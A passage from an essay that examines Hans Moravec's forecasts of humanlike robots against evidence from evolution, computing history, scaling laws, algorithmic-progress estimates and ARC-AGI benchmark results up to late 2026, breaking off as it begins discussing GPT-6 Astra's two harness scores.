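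Honeybees are harder to fit into Moravec's comparison. A bee's brain weighs about a milligram, so his rule gives it only 50 MIPS. According to Shulman and Bostrom, a honeybee has just under a million neurons, and Moravec described behaviour at that level as fast and interesting but stereotyped. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a colour at the entrance and found sugar water in the arm marked with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with patterns of lines, the bees still chose the matching arm. Bees that had learned to match smells could also match colours. They had apparently learned the general rule "choose whatever is the same", a simple form of the abstraction that Moravec placed at the human stage.

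The bees needed dozens of trials, and matching colours is far from reasoning about everyday life. Moravec could also argue that if such skills need less computing than he supposed, robots could have them sooner. But in that case, a table that puts abstraction at 100 million MIPS is a poor guide to when a robot will first show it.

### An animal's speed without its behaviour

Moravec supported his scale in 2000 by matching well-known robots with living things. Around 1950 William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises", each with a light sensor and two vacuum-tube amplifiers. They circled a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge. Moravec compared them to bacteria. In the early 1960s a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the Beast, which used a few dozen transistors to cruise corridors and plug itself into wall sockets. Moravec compared it to a *Paramecium*,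 a single-celled animal that hunts bacteria. He compared the Stanford Cart of 1980 to a slug, research robots of the early 1990s with 10 MIPS to tiny fish or middling insects, and his own 1,000-MIPS robots of 2000 to guppies.

These matches rest on a few chosen behaviours. The guppy-like robots built detailed three-dimensional maps of their surroundings, processing about one view per second. A guppy also finds food, escapes predators and courts mates. Some robots got lost when someone moved a bar code, and Moravec compared them with ants that lose a scent trail. But he admitted that insects take lethal risks and lead more interesting lives than robots.

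Moravec could fairly say that a delivery robot has no use for courtship, and that engineers will copy only the skills that customers want. But faster computers did not automatically bring even those skills. In 2007 his company Seegrid was selling warehouse vehicles with about 5,000 MIPS, the figure he gave in 1999 for a lizard and for a robot that could do almost any simple chore. The vehicles towed loads along routes that a person had first shown them. Moravec said that finding and picking up the loads was still to come.

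### The argument from evolutionary time

Moravec also estimated when humanlike robots would arrive without using computing speeds at all. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Self-contained robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. Engineers were therefore working

200 million ÷ 20 = 10 million

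times as fast as evolution. The other 350 million years, from guppy-like brains to human ones, would take them 350 million ÷ 10 million = 35 years. Counted from 2003, that gives 2038. Elsewhere in the same article, Moravec was more cautious and wrote that the humanlike robot was possible within 50 years.

The 2038 date depends heavily on the 20-year figure. In his 2000 list of robots, Moravec compared the introduction of computer control, around 1970, with the arrival of the first animals with nervous systems, and he put guppy-like robots 30 years later, at 2000. At that slower pace, the remaining 350 million years of evolution would take about 52 years, which moves the date to 2055.

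Moravec had another way of reaching the factor of ten million. He compared the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems with the number of bits in the memories of large computers:

| Neurons or bits | Nervous systems | Computer memory |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Over 570 million years ago (wormlike animals) | About 1940 |
| 100,000 | 470 million years ago (primitive fish) | 1955 |
| A few million | 370 million years ago (early amphibians) | 1965 |
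| Several billion | Soon after 65 million years ago (early primates) | 1995 |
| About 100 billion | Today (humans) | Within five years of 2000 |

Computer memory grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years, but this comparison can't be used to predict when humanlike robots will arrive. Moravec said that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, and taken literally, the match implied that a computer would hold a human mind by 2005. The comparison also measures the growth of computers, which premise 1 already covers, rather than how quickly engineers learn to program them.

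Moravec's calculation of 35 years assumes that engineers will need time in proportion to the time evolution took. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons why engineers might be faster. Much of natural selection was for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and selection often worked against bigger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Engineers can also skip some problems that evolution had to solve, such as the chemistry that powers a cell, because robots run on electricity.

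On the other hand, evolution ran an enormous number of trials at once. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec put the total at no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments". Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that 10^19 insects are alive at any one time. They also calculated what it would take to rerun the process on a computer. Allowing for 10^25 neurons in all the world's animals, a billion years of evolution, and 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple model of a neuron, finishing in one year would require

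10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 FLOP/s.

The leading supercomputer they cite ran at 10^16, and they concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Moravec expected engineers, guided by what biologists know about animals, to make far fewer trials than a blind rerun of evolution would need. If so, the speed of evolution is weak evidence of how long the engineers will take.

Rational thought, a more recent skill, shows how unreliable the conversion is. Moravec wrote that such thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. At ten million times the speed of evolution, engineers would add it to a robot in under four days. He did think that reasoning was much easier to program than seeing and moving, but researchers had been working on it since the 1950s.

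### Whether evolution's success is misleading

Moravec argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution may have succeeded on Earth by luck. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there, since nobody on the other planets could ask. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

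How much this objection damages Moravec's argument depends on a disputed question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Every civilisation finds that it evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the fact that humans exist favours neither possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. There are vastly more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption strongly supports Moravec. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence.

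The selection effect also undermines Moravec's use of evolutionary time. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and outsiders hear only about successful attempts. Some locks would normally take minutes and others days. In the rare successes, all the hard locks take about the same time, because anyone who got stuck on one ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would seem to take only 12 to 18 minutes. Similarly, if one step towards human intelligence was extremely unlikely, we could not tell from the 350 million years since guppy-like brains appeared.

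The selection effect can't explain away the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human observers had to have intelligent ancestors, but they didn't need these other animals to be intelligent. Since these animals developed memory, learning and tool use on separate evolutionary branches, such abilities are probably not extremely hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, which may have been a stroke of luck. They also caution that a crow's brain may work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't grow into a general reasoner.

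The lock example also implies a limit on the number of unlikely, or "hard", steps. If evolution had needed many of them, it would probably have used nearly all the time available, but Earth should stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. In the same model, probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

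This evidence supports Moravec's lower stages better than his last one. Many animals developed the abilities of his mouse and monkey stages independently, but human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Shulman lists three possible explanations in a set of slides: human-level intelligence may evolve easily from simple nervous systems, the step from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to human-level intelligence may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. We can't use the lack of a second human-level species to choose between them, because the first one may have prevented others from evolving. People have already driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche that another toolmaking species would need.

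## Whether ability follows computing power

Premise 4 is that once a robot's controller is as fast as an animal's brain, engineers can give the robot roughly that animal's abilities. Its defenders have made three different claims. The first is that computing power is *necessary*, so a slow machine can't have the abilities however cleverly people program it. The second is that computing power *sets the pace*, so abilities improve about as fast as researchers' machines do. The third is that computing power is *sufficient*, so once the machines are fast enough, ordinary engineering will produce the abilities without major new ideas. Moravec's forecast depends on something close to the third claim, but most of his evidence is for the second.

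### Moravec and McCarthy in 1976

Moravec made the case for raw power in an essay of May 1976, while he was a student working on computer vision at Stanford. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each million-point image, and that it handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, took at least 160 seconds to do one, so it was

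10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

times too slow. He allowed a factor of ten for work that a computer could skip, but took a million as the general gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems.

He compared artificial intelligence to flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled until their engines were powerful enough for their weight. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, even a roof shingle, and engineers can improve the wings later. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in artificial intelligence and were wasting effort looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist. With faster machines, they could try competing methods and keep the ones that worked.

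John McCarthy, who had given the field its name and was Moravec's adviser, replied later that month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), McCarthy used to joke that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. But McCarthy granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

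McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions to vision were known "simply false", and his best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If a method lacks only speed, a slow computer can still run it, given enough time. Applying all 1,000 operations to one picture would take the PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The laboratory's new KL-10 would need only nine hours. If a brute-force solution existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single photograph.

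Nobody could give that demonstration in 1976, so speed was not the only thing missing. But McCarthy's argument doesn't refute Moravec's point about experiments. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each result can run about 200 experiments a year, and finding a method that works may take thousands. People may therefore need a fast machine to discover a program that a slow one could run.

### Thirty years near 1 MIPS

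Moravec (1978) complained in a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, that researchers had "swept under the rug" the possibility that their machines were far too weak. He blamed wishful thinking and a fear that funders would decide artificial intelligence was impractical. The largest scientific computers of the time were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 model that most researchers used, but cost around $10 million rather than half a million.

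By 1998 Moravec had turned this complaint into an explanation for the field's slow progress. In the late 1950s the few artificial intelligence (AI) centres had some of the world's largest computers, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. The first reasoning and translation programs were disappointing, and afterwards funders paid only for medium-sized machines. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and researchers spent almost all of the 1970s on PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s they bought cheaper computers of about the same speed, until many had their own $10,000 workstation. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS. After 1990 that figure doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

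If computing power had been holding the field back, the few areas that had fast machines should have kept improving. Chess was Moravec's main example. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion. Moravec credited a few good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

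For computer vision, he listed what programs could do with live camera images at each speed:

| MIPS | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 | Follow a complex patch in shades of grey |
| 100 | Follow a road, as Navlab did |
| 1,000 | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

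The last row is an extrapolation from programs that took about an hour to find the objects at 10 MIPS. A machine a thousand times faster would need under four seconds.

Programs that read printed text followed a similar path. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition had also moved to learning from examples, as in Sphinx II. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so the same proof would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

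The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but in the 1990s researchers also gained better algorithms and more recorded speech and text for programs to learn from. Chess is stronger evidence because chess researchers had fast machines when most other AI researchers did not. Even in chess, though, better programs later greatly reduced the hardware needed, which is how Pocket Fritz 4 could play at grandmaster level on a phone.

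### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought Moravec had drawn his evidence from the wrong fields. Many researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they believed computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought progress was limited by how much a program knew. Hanson argued that if they were right, there was no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers.

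Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. Most human intelligence is unconscious, he said, and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would necessarily speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec answered that computing power was the "pacing factor" at the time, but that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more of it. He added that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would provide it. This concedes much of Hanson's point, since it makes progress depend on data and robot sales as well as on computing power.

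Hanson also asked whose computers mattered. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the fastest machine that any researcher had, Moravec needed to show that nobody had a fast one before 1990. Hanson mentioned the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Moravec had tried running his robot-mapping program on one in 1992, but the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful speed, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation.

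Moravec then built a simple model of the trade-off between researchers and machines. It starts with 1,000 researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Human-level intelligence takes 100 million MIPS, a million times as much, and the cost of computing halves every year. Since a million is about 2^20, a researcher's computer becomes fast enough in about year 20. The date comes sooner if fewer people share the money for computers:

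| Researchers | Computing power for each, relative to the first row | Human-level intelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 |

Also spending the saved salaries on computers would bring the dates forward by a year at most. A more serious problem is that the model assumes the researchers will always finish the software by the time the hardware is ready, which is the point in dispute. Moravec himself doubted that ten people could do it. He wrote that many discoveries are a matter of luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

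Hanson replied that the model needed a *production function*, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers can run with machines of a given speed. He pointed out that leaving it out had an absurd consequence, because if researchers stayed equally productive however many there were, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody had such a formula in 1998, but researchers have since measured parts of it for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

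### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Moravec's argument has become more popular as neural networks have improved. The researcher Samuel Albanie has revived it as the "compute theory of everything", according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*. The best-known modern version is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

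Sutton's examples overlap with Moravec's. In chess, programs that relied on massive search outperformed programs built on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical programs beat programs that used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing.

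Sutton's claim is narrower than Moravec's premise. He argued that researchers should look for methods that can use extra computing speed, not that a faster machine would make any program intelligent. Someone has to find such a method before the extra speed can help.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that human ingenuity had only moved to another part of the work. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praised rely on convolution, a design that lets a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People built in that ability, and a network that had to learn it would need vastly more computing. People also choose the networks' structure and label their training images. Even then, one network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that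 stop signs are red. Brooks added that a child can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions.

A later experiment partly supports both men. In 2020 researchers at Google trained an image-recognition network that did not use convolution. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. As Sutton would expect, more training made the built-in knowledge unnecessary. But Brooks's point about data also holds, because the network needed hundreds of times as many images.

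### What scaling laws predict

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, data or training compute. For language models, researchers usually measure performance by the *loss*. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

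Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small language models and found that their loss followed

*L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^−0.093,

where *C* is the training compute and *A* is a constant. The 1.9 is a floor that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above the floor. With ten times the training compute, the part above the floor shrinks to 10^−0.093 = 0.81 of its size, and the loss falls to 2.71. The typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from 5.5% to 6.7%. Halving the part above the floor takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times the compute, which is nearly eleven doublings.

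AI chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so a developer with a fixed budget would need about 27 years to get eleven doublings. But developers have also raised their budgets. The training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which gives a 1,700-fold increase, or nearly eleven doublings, in a little over five years.

The exponent varies with the training text and with how the developer divides it into tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154, which means that halving the part of the loss above the floor takes only about 90 times the computing power. With either exponent, performance improves smoothly with computing power, much as Moravec expected, but each further improvement takes more computing power than the last. The formula also predicts only the average loss, not the loss at which a model will be able to do arithmetic or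 plan a journey.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead studied the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In their formula, ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score *y*, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), so a model that scored 50% would score 69%. With a hundred times the compute, it would score 83%.

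The best model in Mertens and colleagues' last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best in their first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is 3.7 tenfold increases, and since each adds 0.79 to the log-odds, together they add 2.9. Improvements in algorithms across the industry were equivalent to only 7.5 times the compute, which added 0.7 to the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models.

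Computing power explains much less about the other models. Across all 809, it accounts for about a third of the differences in scores. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency use their training compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell fifty-fold during the period. Computing power therefore determined how fast the largest models improved, while developers of small ones gained a great deal from better methods.

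### How much came from better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to AlexNet, a network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012. By 2019, training a network to the same standard took 44 times less computing. They calculated that Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times as efficient over those seven years. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that choosing an easier or harder standard could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of about ten.

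Estimates for language models differ even more. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for a bias in the data might reduce this estimate by a factor of about ten.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, removed recent improvements from it one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. The improvements and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other known improvements brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

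Their proposed explanation is that some improvements save more computing power as models get larger. In their experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly poor loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage grows to 352-fold. A better balance between model size and amount of training text multiplies this by 3.7, and smaller improvements multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.

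The yearly rates differ enough to change any forecast:

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho's 2024 estimate, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large training budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training budgets | 2012–2023 | 1.3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, language models | Early 2023 to late 2024 | 3.5-fold |

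Over ten years, the lowest of these rates would make training about 15 times as efficient, and the highest more than 250,000 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale and got estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 30% a year. By most of these estimates, better methods have cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance more than cheaper chips have.

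Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of this progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer model designs with the gains from newer collections of text. In 2019 a standard collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 developers could draw on the whole internet and use a trained program to choose the most useful pages. Patel and Han credit the text with most of the progress, but warn against concluding that the work on model design hardly mattered.

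This supports Hanson's view that knowledge can be a bottleneck of its own. It also partly supports Moravec, because collecting, filtering and training on so much text takes a lot of computing.

### Necessary, pace-setting or sufficient

Nobody has proved that human-level intelligence requires more computing power than McCarthy had in 1976, because nobody knows the most efficient program. But the methods that have come closest need far more. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, does about 2 billion operations for each token. A 1-MIPS computer would take more than half an hour per token, and the PDP-10 Moravec described had only about 262,000 memory locations, far too few to hold the model. Someone asking a question might wait that long for an answer, but a robot can't wait if it has to catch a falling cup. Computing power is therefore necessary in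 practice, especially for robots.

The claim that computing power determines the pace of progress holds best for the largest language models, but there it concerns the compute used for training. Premise 4 concerns the compute used to run the robot, which depends on the speed of its controller. The two can change independently. For example, a manufacturer can improve a robot without changing its controller by training the software for longer or on better data. Training compute has also grown largely because developers spend more, while Moravec's curve tracks only speed per dollar.

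The evidence suggests that computing power alone is not sufficient. Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, roughly a billion times what a PDP-10 could do, so McCarthy's hypothetical machine now exists. But the language models that run on it depend on ideas nobody had in 1976, including the Transformer, introduced in 2017. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, matching the performance of a large 2023 model with an LSTM would take more than 3,000 times as much computing.

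However, the same experiments support Moravec's argument that researchers need fast machines to find good ideas. In a small test, the Transformer looks about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. Only much larger tests would show it to be hundreds of times as efficient, so researchers with slow computers could easily have underrated it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects new ideas to matter more again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and 2026 onwards another age of research, give or take a few years. Robots face a further obstacle. The internet supplied the text for language models, but it has no comparable record of what a hand feels and does as it picks up a cup.

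## Abstraction and generalisation in machines

Moravec's fifth premise is that engineers can add abstraction and generalisation to a robot that already sees, moves and rehearses its actions about as well as a monkey. Language models have since gained a lot of both abilities, but they have no bodies, and they did so before any robot could get around as well as a mouse.

### One ability without the other

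A child abstracts a rule when they conclude from a few sums that order never matters in addition. Someone who learned to drive in a small car in Ohio generalises when they safely drive a hired van in Portugal, even if they can't explain what the two kinds of driving have in common.

A machine can generalise without abstracting. One simple program recognises a handwritten digit by comparing it, pixel by pixel, with 60,000 stored examples and choosing the label of the closest match. It gets well over 90% of new digits right without finding any rule for what makes a digit a 7. But it fails if the digit's black and white are swapped, so it generalises only to digits that look much like the stored ones.

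Gelernter's geometry program could abstract but hardly generalise. It reasoned about all triangles at once but could do nothing outside geometry. A language model can fail to generalise even within a single game. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* describes a model that worked out on the first level of a puzzle game that movements were mirrored, but on the second level invented rules that didn't exist, such as "drilling".

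### Moravec's recipe for reasoning

In 1999 Moravec expected the reasoning part of a humanlike robot to develop from theorem provers and expert systems, which already planned routes, configured computers and searched seismic data for oil. The robot's internal simulation would connect the programs' symbols to real things, serving the same purpose as the diagrams in Gelernter's program.

That program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove that two lines are equally long, for example, it could try to prove that they are matching sides of two identical triangles. But a figure may contain many pairs of triangles, and each pair leads to further statements to prove. So the program also stored a diagram as a list of coordinates and checked each statement against it before trying to prove it. If two triangles were not identical in the diagram, the program dropped that pair,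 because a theorem has to hold in every correct diagram.

Using a diagram to rule out options can save a huge amount of searching. Suppose a proof takes five steps and the program has ten options at each, giving 10^5 = 100,000 possible routes. If the diagram rules out eight of the ten options each time, only 2^5 = 32 routes are left. The diagram can't replace the proof, though, because a statement may be true in one drawing by accident.

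A robot could use its simulation in the same way. Suppose it considers the general rule that a tray can carry anything that fits on it. It puts a full fish tank on the simulated tray, the tray tips over, and the robot drops the rule. If a rule passes many such tests, the robot can reason with it without simulating every tray in the house. Moravec described the simulator as a "two-way conduit" because it would also turn the robot's conclusions into actions on real objects.

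### How abstract ability arrived

Broad abstract ability came instead from neural networks trained on text. Developers first trained a network to predict the next token in a large amount of writing. They then gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for correct answers. Networks trained this way write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Moravec had expected robots at the mouse stage to learn from reward, but to learn things like not banging their elbows.

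OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems by July 2026, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if a network of points joined by lines cannot be split by removing any one line, some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the work it claims is far more abstract than anything Moravec expected before the human stage. The model had neither a robot's body nor the simulator that Moravec thought thousands of programmers would have to build.

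Moravec predicted in 2000 that reasoning programs would continue to lack broad verbal common sense. He meant programs that work with explicit symbols and rules, and he may have been right about those. He did not foresee that a neural network could learn so much common sense from text.

A possible defence of Moravec is that the people who wrote the text had bodies. They had dropped cups and carried trays, so a network trained on their writing learned from physical experience at second hand. That helps to explain why language models can answer questions about trays. But it also means that a machine can abstract without having had the experience itself, which Moravec assumed was necessary in his sequence of stages.

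### Moravec's paradox and the order of arrival

In *Mind Children*, Moravec pointed out that computers could already play checkers and take intelligence tests like adults, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

In 2003 Moravec argued that people are badly equipped for arithmetic, using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. He calculated that a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would do 10^12 calculations a second, a million times as many as a 1-MIPS computer.

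Moravec thought narrow reasoning was easy for machines, and computers had done it since the 1950s. He put reasoning last in his sequence because he meant reasoning about everyday life, which he thought required a working model of the world. He expected robots to acquire that model by perceiving and moving.

The paradox has held up better than the sequence. Language models now do advanced mathematics, while robots still struggle with many things that small animals do. This is roughly what one would expect from the paradox, but it contradicts the sequence, in which robots become mouse-like and monkey-like before machines can reason about the world in general.

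Moravec's paradox isn't a reliable law. On Moravec's account, machines should have mastered conversation before object recognition, because object recognition evolved much earlier. Yet by 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a practised person on a standard test of naming objects in photographs, years before any machine could hold a good conversation. The availability of data may explain this order better than evolution does. The internet had plenty of labelled photographs, and later enough text for language models.

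In Moravec's forecast, humanlike robots come after the monkey stage, once engineers have added abstract reasoning. If robot makers can buy that reasoning ready-made, they no longer have to wait for this step, and the remaining delay comes from perception and movement, and from connecting the reasoning to them.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

A high exam score doesn't show whether a model worked out a rule or saw similar questions in training. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the first of the ARC-AGI tests to reduce this problem. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule, such as "fill each closed shape with red", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to abstract the rule from these examples and generalise it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers doesn't help much.

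The ARC Prize foundation now runs the tests. In March 2025 it launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. According to ARC Prize (2025), at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but language models without a separate reasoning process scored 0%, and reasoning models scored single-digit percentages.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn how the game works, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a model that finishes a level by trying everything scores badly.

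When the games came out, ARC Prize (2026) gave humans a score of 100% and the best AI 0.26%. The human score means that people could solve every game, not that everyone did. From the published game logs, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% if scored the same way as the models.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | | |
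| Early 2024 | Best system | About 34% | | |
| Late 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | | |
| Late 2025 | Contest winner | | 24% | |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

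The scores up to 2025 are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because they come from contests and research systems, some of which ran under tight computing limits. They are still a useful test of whether bigger networks alone bring abstraction. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second test, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold from 2020 to early 2024, yet the best score on the first test was still only about 34%.

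The next gains came from new methods. The best eligible entry in the 2024 contest used test-time training, which trains a network a little further on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the 2025 winner built on that entry and added many computer-generated puzzles. Commercial developers made progress by training models to reason at length. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also credits scaffolding, software that organises a model's repeated attempts, with much of the progress on the grid puzzles. More computing power helped once researchers had methods that could use it, which is closer to Sutton's argument than to Moravec's.

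A model that does well on the grid puzzles can still do badly in the games. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The player of a game has to find out what to look at, without the chosen examples that come with a grid puzzle.

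### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on which of two *harnesses* ARC Prize used. A harness is the program that sends a model the state of the game, passes the model's chosen action back to the game and decides how much of the past the model can see.

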